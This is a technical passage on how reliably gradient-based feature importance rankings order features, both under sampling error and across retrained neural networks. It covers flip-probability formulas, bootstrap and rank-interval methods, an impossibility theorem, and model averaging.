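Two features with close scores can come out in the wrong order because of which samples the analyst happened to use. For a fixed model and independent samples, the average absolute gradient estimates the score that an infinite sample would give. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) separates this sampling error from the uncertainty in fitting the model, which can also change the order after retraining.

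### The chance of a wrong order

Let D_i be the difference between the absolute gradients of features j and k at sample i:

D_i = |∂f(x_i)/∂x_j| − |∂f(x_i)/∂x_k|

The average of D_i over N samples is the gap between the two scores. If D_i has a true mean Δ above zero and a standard deviation σ, the gap has a standard error of σ/√N. For large N the gap is roughly normally distributed, so the chance that it comes out negative is

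P(wrong order) ≈ Φ(−Δ√N/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With Δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.6, the order is wrong 34 percent of the time at N = 25, 20 percent at N = 100, 5 percent at about N = 390 and 1 percent at about N = 780. Two analysts who each drew their own 100 samples would disagree about the order 32 percent of the time, since either could be wrong.

Solving for a 5 percent chance of getting the order wrong gives N = 2.71σ²/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses the same formula to choose how many retrained models to average.

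Both features' gradients come from the same samples, so σ must be the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the two absolute gradients have standard deviations s_j and s_k and a correlation r, then

σ² = s_j² + s_k² − 2r·s_j·s_k

The correlation can be high because a sigmoid output multiplies every feature's gradient at a sample by the same factor, z(1 − z). If both standard deviations are 1 and r is 0.82, σ is 0.6. An analyst who treated the scores as independent would calculate σ as 1.41 and collect about 2,160 samples instead of 390.

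Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets, using differences between retrained models instead of differences between samples. For gaps of 0.5 to 1 standard deviations, the formula predicted a flip rate of 22.7 percent, and they observed 22.9 percent. For gaps below 0.5, it predicted 40 percent, but they observed 18 percent. If the differences were normally distributed, the features' order would flip at least 31 percent of the time in that range, so many of the differences were probably far from normal. An average over many samples is usually closer to normal, but a few very large gradients can make the approximation inaccurate.

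### Steep models

Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)) and x is uniform from −1 to 1. The output rises by 1 over a range of 2, so the true score is 0.5, the same as for a straight line. If p is the output, the slope is 1000p(1 − p), and the mean squared slope is

½ ∫ (f′)² dx = ½ ∫ 1000p(1 − p) dp = 1000/12 ≈ 83.3

The standard deviation of the gradient is therefore √(83.3 − 0.25), or about 9.1. At N = 1,000 the standard error is 0.29, which is 58 percent of the score. The straight line has the same slope everywhere, so its score has no sampling error.

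The error is so large because 90 percent of the score comes from values of x within 0.003 of zero, where only about three samples in a thousand lie. One in twenty datasets of 1,000 samples has none in that range. For a sigmoid of steepness k, the standard error is about √(k/3N) times the score, so the number of samples N must grow in proportion to k to keep the same relative error. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 33,000 samples here.

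Now add a feature with a constant slope of 0.4. It should rank below x, but at N = 1,000 the formula gives a 36 percent chance that it ranks above. The real chance is closer to 40 percent, because the score of x has a skewed distribution. Caraker and colleagues use the Berry–Esseen theorem to limit the error of the normal approximation. For an average of N independent differences, the theorem puts the error at no more than

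0.4748 · E|D − Δ|³ / (σ³√N)

For this pair the limit is 33 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. They warn that the error can be large whenever scores have heavy tails.

Measuring the change over a finite step reduces the noise. With a step of 0.1, the change divided by the step is 10 for the one sample in twenty that crosses the threshold and almost 0 for the rest. The average is still 0.5, but the standard error at N = 1,000 falls from 58 to 14 percent of the average.

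### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The median and the trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the smallest and largest values, are less sensitive to rare large gradients, but both are practically zero for the steep sigmoid. Leaving out the top 5 percent removes every sample within 0.05 of the threshold, where the whole rise in the output occurs. A feature with a constant slope of 0.1 would then rank above x in almost every dataset. This order is stable but does not reflect influence, because x moves the output by 1 and the other feature moves it by only 0.2.

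The same happens with small groups. In the potassium example, only the 2 percent of patients with kidney failure have a nonzero gradient, so the median and the 5 percent trimmed mean are both zero.

Trimming helps when the extreme gradients come from faulty records, such as mistyped values. For normally distributed values, the median needs 57 percent more samples than the mean to reach the same standard error. It is sensible to rank by the mean and use the trimmed mean as a check. If the two orders differ, a few samples determine the ranking, and the analyst should look at them.

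### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

To see how much a ranking varies, an analyst can compute it on two separate samples and measure how well the results agree. Spearman's rank correlation uses δ_j, the difference between feature j's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j δ_j² / (d(d² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which is d(d − 1)/2 for d features. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Top-k overlap is the share of the first k features that the two rankings have in common.

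The table compares a ranking of 100 features with three altered versions of it. The correlations in the last row are averages over random orders.

| Alteration | Spearman | Kendall | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five features in reverse order | 0.9998 | 0.996 | 100% |
| Places 1–5 swapped with places 6–10 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0% |
| First ten unchanged, other 90 in random order | 0.27 | 0.19 | 100% |

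Two rankings can thus have a correlation of 0.998 and share none of their top five features, or have a correlation of 0.27 and agree exactly on the top ten. If only the top of the list matters, the analyst should report the overlap and order of the top features.

In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) give a milder example from real data. They ranked features by average absolute Shapley attribution on seven datasets, using 50, 100 or 300 samples, and compared each ranking with one that used up to 600 samples. On air-quality data, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.96, 0.98 and 0.98 over 20 random splits, and the top-5 overlap averaged 92, 95 and 94 percent. One wrong feature lowers a split's overlap to 80 percent, so these averages correspond to a different top five in about 8, 5 and 6 of the 20 splits.

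On the other six datasets, the average correlation was at least 0.99 even with 50 samples. Two of these datasets had five or fewer usable features, so their top-5 overlap had to be 100 percent. No single number of samples suits every dataset, because the gaps between the scores differ.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that the top features were more stable than their exact order. It varied the number of background samples, which Shapley methods use to fill in absent features. Plain gradients don't have this source of noise because they need no background samples.

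### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error from a single dataset. The analyst stores the absolute gradients in a table with one row per sample, draws N rows at random with replacement, averages them and sorts the features. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the ranks vary. Each row has to be drawn whole so that the gradients from one sample stay together. The model does not have to run again, so the procedure takes little compute even for a large network.

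*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) resamples the rows of a vehicle dataset 100 times to estimate how often each feature outranks the next on its own importance score. Its results also show why separate error bars are a poor test of order. A tyre feature scores 0.370 and engine speed scores 0.356, and their 95 percent intervals overlap slightly. But there is still good evidence for the order, because the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error even if the two scores are independent.

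The share of resamples in which one feature ranks above another is not the probability that it truly ranks higher. If two features are exactly tied, that share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so in about one dataset in five, one of them will rank higher in at least 90 percent of the resamples.

### Simultaneous intervals for ranks

With many features, some pairs will look clearly separated by chance. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and if all the features were tied, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would give about 61 false orders on average. To account for this, *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) gives each feature an interval of possible ranks, with a chosen probability that every interval contains its feature's true rank. A feature's true rank is the one it would have in an infinite sample from the same population.

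The method has four steps.

1. For each pair of features, run a paired t-test in each direction on the per-sample scores.
2. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest by the number of tests K, the next by K − 1, and so on, without letting any adjusted value fall below the one before it.
3. For each feature, count the features that score significantly higher. Its best possible rank is 1 plus that number.
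4. Count the features that score significantly lower. Its worst possible rank is d minus that number.

Their main example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 records each and ranked the features by average absolute Shapley attribution. One order appeared in 69.4 percent of the samples, and another, with working day and month swapped, appeared in 29.1 percent. If the wrong order appears 29 percent of the time at N = 50, the flip formula implies that samples of about 450 records would reduce this to 5 percent.

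For one sample of 50, they computed the following intervals at the 90 percent level. Rank 1 is the top.

| Feature | Score | Observed rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

Working day could rank third to fifth, because hour and year score significantly higher and weather and day score significantly lower. The table also shows that only hour, year, temperature and working day could be in the top three.

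Neuhof and Benjamini compared their method with a simple bootstrap that takes an interval from each feature's resampled ranks. In some of the 486 simulated settings, which had 10 to 50 features, the bootstrap intervals contained all the true ranks less often than they should. The intervals from Neuhof and Benjamini's method contained them all almost 100 percent of the time against a target of 90 percent, so they are wider than necessary.

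The method failed when scores had very long tails. In one simulation with 30 features, the intervals based on Holm's procedure contained all the true ranks in 8 percent of datasets at N = 100 and in 1 percent at N = 3,000. A bootstrap-based adjustment did better, but its success rate also fell, from 63 to 14 percent. More data made the results worse, probably because the intervals narrowed faster than the averages settled. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test in such cases, but a test of medians or trimmed means may favour a different order than a test of means would.

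They tested the method on Shapley and permutation scores, not on gradients. The bike model consists of decision trees, for which the average absolute gradient would be useless. The calculation also works for gradients, because it uses only a table of per-sample scores. But long tails could be a bigger problem for gradients. A Shapley attribution can't exceed the range of the model's output. For the steep sigmoid that range is 1, but the gradient reaches 250.

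The number of samples needed depends more on how close together the scores are than on how many comparisons there are. Getting all 50 features in the right order with 95 percent probability takes about 3.5 times as many samples as getting one equally close pair right, based on a simple upper bound on the total error. But if the scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.02 apart with 50 features and 0.25 apart with five. With the same σ, each neighbouring pair among the 50 needs 150 times as many samples as a neighbouring pair among the five.

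Useless features make the intervals especially wide. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had scores of exactly zero, so each of those 31 could occupy any of the last 31 places. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest removing such features before ranking the rest, which requires a way to decide whether a score is any higher than a useless feature would get.

### Testing ranks from the top down

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the top ranks in order. They first test whether the highest-scoring feature really ranks first, using a p-value that accounts for their choosing it because it scored highest. If it passes, they test the second feature against the remaining ones, and continue down the list until a test fails. This avoids correcting for all possible pairs, and on German credit data it tended to verify more ranks than a method based on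 Holm's procedure.

They evaluated the test on neural networks for five datasets, explaining 30 inputs from each and repeating every calculation 50 times. With an allowed error rate of 10 percent, the highest observed error rate for any input was 8 percent. On the credit data, the test could typically verify only one or two ranks. At the 5 percent level, it could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

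If a test fails, the analyst can estimate how many samples a new attempt needs. For paired gradients, with z = 1.96 for a test at the 5 percent level, the formula becomes

N = (z/Δ)²σ²

In the earlier example, with Δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.6, this gives about 550 samples. With that many, the test would succeed only half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. An 80 percent chance of success requires about 1,130 samples, nearly three times the 390 needed to get the order right 95 percent of the time.

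Adding samples until an ordinary test succeeds isn't valid, because each repeat of the test is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One is a sequential test, which compares the likelihood of the data under the two possible orders and uses a threshold strict enough that the analyst can check after every batch. The other is to discard the data for the two features and draw a fresh sample of the calculated size.

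The fresh-sample version had error rates of up to 10 percent when 10 percent was allowed. The sequential version made fewer errors but often ran out of samples. It failed to verify the order of the top five for all inputs in nine of ten settings, although it could verify which features were in the top five.

These experiments used Shapley attributions and LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to random variations of the input. The noise came from randomness in calculating the attributions for a single input. A plain gradient at one sample has no such noise, but the average gradient does vary with the random choice of samples. The sequential version suits gradients better, since one backward pass gives the gradients of all features and discarding two of them saves no computation.

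The theory also assumes independent, normally distributed scores, which Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, consider rare in practice. Their method retrains models on random subsets and gradually drops the weaker features. For gradients, the test is too cautious if it ignores a positive correlation between two features' scores, and too lenient if it ignores a negative one. A negative correlation could arise if the two features matter for different groups of samples.

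### Attribution separability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose another measure. They run an explanation method many times on the same input, estimate the distribution p of one feature's score and the distribution q of another's, and compute

distance = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which all pairs among the top k features are at least 0.9 apart.

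For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, a distance of 0.9 means that their means differ by 2.67s. If the scores are independent, the chance of a wrong order is about 3 percent, so the threshold is fairly strict. But the measure ignores pairing. In the example with s_j = s_k = 1 and r = 0.82, the two average scores reach a distance of 0.9 only at about N = 2,850, while the paired formula gives a 3 percent chance of a wrong order at about N = 510.

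Conti and colleagues ran Shapley attributions, LIME, a method based on counterfactual examples and a random baseline 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. Shapley attributions were generally the most stable, and on two datasets they hardly varied between runs. With LIME, a longer list can be more reliable than a shorter one. On data about customers leaving a company, the top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60 percent of inputs, but the top four for only about 30 percent. It therefore makes sense to end a list at a wide gap between scores rather than at a round number.

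A plain gradient always gives the same score on the same samples, so it would appear perfectly stable by this measure. To apply the measure to gradients, the analyst should use the distributions of bootstrapped averages. Conti and colleagues also note that a method can be perfectly stable and still wrong, as when it always returns the same arbitrary numbers.

### Dependent samples

All these calculations overstate the evidence if the samples resemble one another. Suppose a study has 20 brain recordings from each of 50 people, and any two differences D_i from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be if the recordings were independent, so the 1,000 recordings give about as much information as 95 independent ones. The bootstrap should resample people, keeping each person's recordings together, instead of resampling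 individual recordings.

For a time series, the usual correction, which Caraker and colleagues apply to the successive trees of a model, is

effective N = N / (1 + 2 Σ_s r_s)

where r_s is the correlation between values s steps apart. If the correlation between hourly values of D_i is 0.9 after one hour, 0.81 after two and so on, the sum is 9, and 1,000 hours are worth about 53 independent samples.

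Importance scores computed from overlapping subsets of one dataset are also dependent. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package for feature importance, offers a correction for permutation importance when models share training data. In its example, the uncorrected intervals were much too narrow. The correction assumes normally distributed scores, and the package labels its use with other importance measures experimental.

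### Shifts in the data

A narrow interval describes only the population that the samples came from. In the earlier example f = a + b², where b is 3 or −3 in a tenth of the samples and close to zero in the rest, a ranks above b, with average absolute gradients of 1 and 0.78. About 170 samples are enough to get this order right 95 percent of the time. If b later takes the values 3 or −3 in more than 14 percent of the data, b should rank first. Collecting more of the old data would then only make the analyst more confident in the outdated order.

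The simplest remedy is to recompute the score on new samples. If new samples aren't available but the analyst knows that large values now make up 20 percent of the data, they can give more weight to the old samples with large values, which raises the score of b to 1.36. The unequal weights reduce the effective number of samples by 10 percent. Reweighting doesn't work for values that never occurred in the old data, because there are no gradients to weight.

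## Does the order survive retraining?

The scores describe only one trained network, however many samples they are averaged over. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the samples in random order, so a second network trained on the same data can predict equally well but give a different ranking. The simplest case is a dataset that contains the same feature twice.

### Two identical inputs

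Suppose a dataset lists a temperature reading twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the outcome equals that reading. The linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts it perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. A linear model's gradients are its weights, so the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10) are equally consistent with the data. The first pair ranks x₁ higher, and the second ranks x₂ higher. The third gives the features scores of 11 and 10, although the outcome rises by only 1 when the temperature rises by 1. More data of this kind can't show which gradients are right, because the gradient for x₁ describes what happens when x₁ changes and x₂ doesn't, and the two are equal in every sample.

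The training procedure settles it instead. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because both multiply the same number. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore keeps its initial value δ, while the sum moves to 1. Training ends at

w₁ = (1 + δ)/2 and w₂ = (1 − δ)/2

Training takes starting weights of (0.3, −0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), and (−0.1, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7). The feature whose weight started higher ranks first, so with random starting weights either feature is equally likely to rank first. Training would reach (11, −10) only if the starting weights differed by 21, far more than they usually do.

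Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among pairs of weights that add up to 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares, so the penalty favours an even split. The penalty shrinks the difference between the weights by a constant factor at each step, which brings the two scores closer together but never changes the sign of the difference. The features end up nearly tied, but their order still comes from the starting weights. Early stopping preserves more of the initial gap. If weight decay halves the difference every 1,000 steps, stopping after 500 leaves 71 percent of it.

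The same argument holds for networks with hidden layers. The weights from x₁ and x₂ to hidden unit h receive identical updates, so without weight decay their difference stays at its random initial value. In the formula for a network with one hidden layer, the gap between the two gradients is

z(1 − z) Σ_h v_h · y_h(1 − y_h) · (w_1h − w_2h)

Training changes the other factors, but every difference in brackets is left over from the initialisation. If training makes the weights much larger, the gap between the two scores becomes small compared with the scores themselves.

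### Strongly correlated inputs

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other. Let x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.98, and let their true weights be 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping the two weights reverses the ranking but raises the mean squared error by only 0.0016, compared with an output variance of 0.99.

The data now determine the order, but training reaches it slowly. The error in the sum of the weights shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and the error in their difference shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. Here the difference takes 99 times as long. By the time training has removed 99 percent of the error in the sum, it has removed less than 5 percent of the error in the difference. The predictions are then almost as good as they will get, so early stopping would probably end training while the starting weights still determine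 the order.

Training to the end leaves the noise in the data. For an outcome with noise variance σ² and n training samples, Caraker and colleagues give a lower limit for the variance of the estimated difference between the two weights:

2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.32, which exceeds the true difference of 0.2. Fitting the model by least squares to a new training set gives the wrong order 26 percent of the time. Reducing this error rate to 5 percent takes about 6,800 training samples, compared with 135 if the features are uncorrelated. Averaging the linear model's gradients over more samples would not reduce the error rate.

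### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem, which they also proved in the proof-checking language Lean. It applies to any method that gives each feature one nonnegative score per model, so it covers the average absolute gradient. It concerns three properties of a ranking:

- The ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
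- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one possible model scores j higher and another scores k higher. The property is named after the film Rashomon, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

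Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features, say j, above the other, k. Because it is stable, it ranks j above k for every model, including one where k has the higher score. But to be faithful to that model, it must rank k above j. This is a contradiction, so no ranking can have all three properties.

The premise certainly holds when features j and k are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the weights attached to j and k in any network then gives a new network that predicts equally well, but with the two features' scores exchanged.

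This argument doesn't require the features to be correlated. Two independent features with equal effects can also rank in either order, but their scores might change only from 1.01 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.01 between networks, which hardly matters. With identical features, the scores can change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. If the features aren't interchangeable, whether the premise holds depends on how much worse a model can predict and still count as equally good.

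Caraker and colleagues list deterministic training as one way to get a stable ranking, but it only hides the instability. They tested it on boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With all random subsampling turned off, every seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) gave the same ranking. But when they kept the seed fixed and trained 50 models on different random subsets of the data, 45 pairs of features had flip rates above 10 percent. An analyst can also build in a preference, such as stronger weight decay on one feature than on the other, but the stable order that results reflects the analyst's choice.

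Users can also give up one of the three properties. Giving up faithfulness helps little when features are interchangeable, because any fixed order is wrong for half the models. Giving up completeness means reporting some features as tied.

Many users, such as an engineer who wants to know what a deployed network responds to, need a ranking that is faithful to that network, not one that is stable across retraining. If the network's weights are (1, 0), a fault in the sensor behind x₁ will ruin the predictions, while a fault in the sensor behind x₂ won't affect them. Ranking x₁ first is correct for this network, and ranking x₂ first is correct for a network with weights (0, 1). But neither ranking describes the data. The first, for example, doesn't show that x₂ carries no information about the outcome. Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction between explaining one model and explaining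 what a class of models learns.

A correct description of one model can still be arbitrary for the people it affects. In a simulation of a lender with 25 retrained models, for 43 percent of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used. The problem is bigger for a biologist searching for disease genes, who is studying the genes and using the network only as a tool.

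*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can give every input the same label and have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. For example, if the label depends only on whether a score z is positive, multiplying z by 2 + sin(100x₂) never changes a label but can make the score very sensitive to x₂. Ordinary training is unlikely to add such rapid oscillations, so the result is weak evidence about how much gradients differ in practice.

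### Breast cancer and loan data

Caraker and colleagues measured the flips in breast cancer data with 569 samples and 30 features, several of which describe the size of cell nuclei in different ways. These experiments used Shapley attributions, not gradients.

Across 20 small networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of features changed order more than 10 percent of the time, and the average flip rate was 28 percent. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, flipped 40 percent of the time. The random sampling in Shapley attributions can also cause flips. But across 20 explanations of a single network, only 47 pairs flipped more than 10 percent of the time with 50 background samples, and 18 with 200, so most of the flips come from differences between the networks.

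Each seed changed the split between training and test data as well as the network's starting weights. For boosted trees, using the same split every time reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102, so the figure of 380 is probably too high as a measure of randomness in training alone.

Correlation doesn't explain all of the flips either. In the paper's grouping, about 301 of the 435 pairs lie within a correlated group, so at least 79 of the unstable pairs involve features from different groups.

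If the networks are close to linear, retraining would probably flip gradient rankings in much the same way as Shapley rankings. In a linear model, a feature's average absolute gradient is its absolute weight, and its average absolute Shapley attribution is that absolute weight times the feature's mean absolute deviation. With standardised features, the two methods therefore give nearly the same order. In a strongly nonlinear network, the orders can differ.

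Caraker and colleagues also tried permutation importance on boosted trees and found that 175 of the 180 pairs with unstable Shapley rankings were unstable under that method too. They conclude that the instability comes from the features rather than the method. But 91 percent of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so about 164 of the 180 would have matched by chance.

The networks were less stable than the boosted trees. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a similar difference when it trained each type of model with 20 seeds on 47 features. It measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.76 and 0.80 for two kinds of tree ensemble and 0.38 for a small network, where two lists typically shared two or three features.

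Correlated features can keep a stable order when one is much more important than the other. In a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, none of which had an unstable order. In one pair, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much to the predictions, so it consistently ranked higher. In the breast cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance swapped places only 2 percent of the time.

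The formula for the chance of a wrong order applies to retraining if σ is the standard deviation, across retrained models, of the difference between two features' scores. Correlation between the features increases σ, and similar importance narrows the gap between their average scores. Features with substantial scores usually swap places often only if they are both correlated and similar in importance.

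In a survey of boosted trees on 77 public datasets, 92 percent of the datasets contained a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, and 68 percent had such a pair with a flip rate above 10 percent. Among datasets with at least 20 features, 93 percent had a correlated pair with a flip rate that high.

### The brain-signal study

Estepp and Christensen (2015), in *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use*, applied Ruck's version of the score to 200 networks. The networks used 37 features from brain, eye and heart recordings to classify whether a person was doing an easy or a hard version of a simulated aircraft-control task. The time between heartbeats had the best average rank, but this was only 11.65. The next best feature averaged 17.32, close to the 19 expected from random ranks.

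These numbers may reflect differences between people rather than instability under retraining. The 200 networks came from 20 people, with ten networks trained on each person's data alone, and people may differ in which signals change when they work harder. A feature that ranks first for 40 percent of people and at a random rank for the rest would have an average rank of 11.8 even if retraining never changed any ranks.

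The top five features also changed when Estepp and Christensen averaged each feature's share of the total score instead of its rank. Blink rate came first with 6.6 percent, although it isn't in the top five by average rank. Only the time between heartbeats is in both top fives. They suggest that some signals separate the two tasks very well but only in some people, while others are weaker but more consistent across people.

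The same data could show the effect of retraining. Each of a person's ten networks was trained on a random 90 percent of that person's samples, and neighbouring samples came from ten-second windows that overlapped by nine seconds, so the ten training sets contained almost the same information. The spread of a feature's rank across one person's networks would therefore mostly reflect the starting weights and other random choices in training. The published averages combine this spread with the differences between people.

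### Gradient rankings over seeds

A few studies have measured gradient rankings across seeds. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, trained ten networks on artificial data with ten features, three of which determined the label. All ten networks were about 98 percent accurate. The same three features always took the top three places in the gradient ranking, and the same one was always third, but the top two swapped places in five of the ten runs.

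The two features that swapped had a correlation of about 0.64. They start out independent but become correlated because the design shifts one down by 10 in 45 percent of the samples and the other up by 10 in another 35 percent. Uçar and Hajiramezanali count an order as correct if it ranks the feature that decides the label in more samples above the other. That is a reasonable definition of importance, but a network's gradients need not follow it, so the five of ten rankings that got the order wrong by this definition may still have described the network correctly.

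The least stable results come from *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), which studied heat stress in corals using measurements of genes and proteins. It selected features by their gradients and compared the selections on an index that is 1 for identical selections and about 0 for random ones. Selections from networks that differed only in their seed scored between 0.00 and 0.06. Those from networks with the same seed but slightly different training samples scored between 0.13 and 0.30, so the starting weights mattered more than the small changes in the data. The paper withdrew its earlier claim that proteins were more important than gene activity.

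Thirteen samples are an extreme case, and the argument about identical inputs explains why. Every update to a hidden unit's first-layer weights is a weighted sum of training samples. With 13 samples and, say, 1,000 features, the updates can change the weights in only 13 of 1,000 independent directions. On average, almost 99 percent of the squared length of the starting weights lies in the other directions, where only weight decay can change it. Smaller starting weights would leave less of this untrained part in the gradients, which agrees with Majdandzic and colleagues' finding that larger starting weights made DNA gradients noisier.

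*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compared the gradients of image networks before and after training and reached the opposite conclusion, that the random initialisation had little effect on the final gradients. Large image datasets constrain the weights in far more directions than 13 samples do. But the comparison can't show that two seeds would give the same ranking, because different starting weights can lead training to different solutions even if no trace of the original gradients remains.

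For text classifiers, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that gradient explanations differed between seeds. Averaging the model's weights over training made the explanations more consistent.

A genetics study found more agreement between rankings from different seeds. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked genes by integrated gradients and measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied across seeds. The typical standard deviation was about 0.10, compared with 0.278 for random rankings. In a list of 1,000 genes, 0.10 is 100 places, so the ranking can separate the top third from the bottom third but is not precise enough to choose ten genes for a laboratory experiment.

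To find what causes the flips, an analyst can follow the design of *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). It varies one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training samples, or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). It then compares the top 5 to 25 percent of features by plain gradient among networks with similar accuracy.

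### Averaging over models

The obvious remedy is to train several networks and average either their scores or their predictions, in the second case taking the gradient of the averaged prediction. The two methods can give different rankings. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are identical and x₃ is independent of them, a network that has learned 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and one that has learned −x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ always make the same predictions.

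| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the first network | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score in the second network | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the two scores | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Score of the averaged model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both methods give the two copies equal scores, but averaging the scores ranks them above x₃, while averaging the models ranks them below it. Averaging the models before taking absolute values lets positive and negative gradients cancel, which removes differences between networks that the data don't support. If a useless feature has a gradient of 0.3 or −0.3 at random in each of 25 networks, its average score is 0.3, but its score in the averaged model is only about 0.05.

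The average of the scores shows how sensitive a typical network is. The averaged model's score is better if that model makes the actual predictions, or if the aim is to learn about the data. If only one network is in use, neither score describes it.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) compared explaining an averaged model with averaging the separate models' scores, using ensembles of ten models and measures such as the loss of accuracy when a feature is left out. Explaining the averaged model gave smaller errors and rankings that agreed more closely across different parts of the data.

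Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue instead for combining the explanations of independently trained models. On the breast cancer data, their method raised the stability of Shapley rankings from 0.376 to 0.925. Simply retraining with different seeds and averaging gave about 0.86, so most of the gain came from using independent models. Choosing the best of 200 models gave only 0.339.

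The two recommendations are similar. Caraker and colleagues average each sample's signed attributions across models. Shapley attributions are additive, so this is equivalent to explaining the averaged model. Gradients are additive in the same way, although neither paper's main results are for gradients.

Ranking features with close scores can require averaging many models. A 5 percent chance of a wrong order again requires 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ and σ now describe differences between models instead of samples. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15 in boosted trees, so the formula gives about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 45 to 30 percent, and that averaging 50 reduced it to zero. But they had trained only 50 models, so the rate probably fell to zero because every average of 50 used the same models.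 For 50 models, the formula gives a 14 percent chance of a wrong order.

Averaging the networks' weights is riskier than averaging their predictions. The two methods give the same result in a linear model, but networks with hidden layers can have the same units in different positions. Suppose that in one network, unit 1 takes x₁ as input and has an output weight of 1, while unit 2 takes x₂ and has an output weight of −1. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Averaging their weights gives both units an output weight of zero, so the averaged network's output doesn't depend on its inputs.

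Uçar and Hajiramezanali got good results by averaging the parameters of shallow networks. Their method trains a small network from each of ten seeds to give each feature an importance weight, then averages the ten networks' parameters. On their artificial data, it found the intended order of the top three features in all ten repetitions, even though the averaged network had a higher loss than the individual ones. Their comparison with gradient rankings was uneven, because each repetition of their method used ten networks and each gradient ranking used one. The method worked less well with five hidden layers, and they say that collinear features would still be hard to rank.

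### Groups and ties

Averaging can't show how important x₁ is without x₂ if the two never differ in the data. It is better to score them together. Moving both copies by one unit changes the output by the sum of their gradients, which is 1 for the gradient pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10). The analyst has to add the signed gradients at each sample before taking the absolute value, because adding the separate scores would give 1, 1 and 21.

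For standardised features in a group, the group score is

S_group = (1/N) Σ_i | Σ_j s_j · ∂f(x_i)/∂x_j |

where s_j is 1, or −1 for a feature that falls when the others rise. In the example with three features, the pair x₁ and x₂ scores 1 in both networks and ties with x₃, which is correct, because one unit of either changes the prediction by 1.

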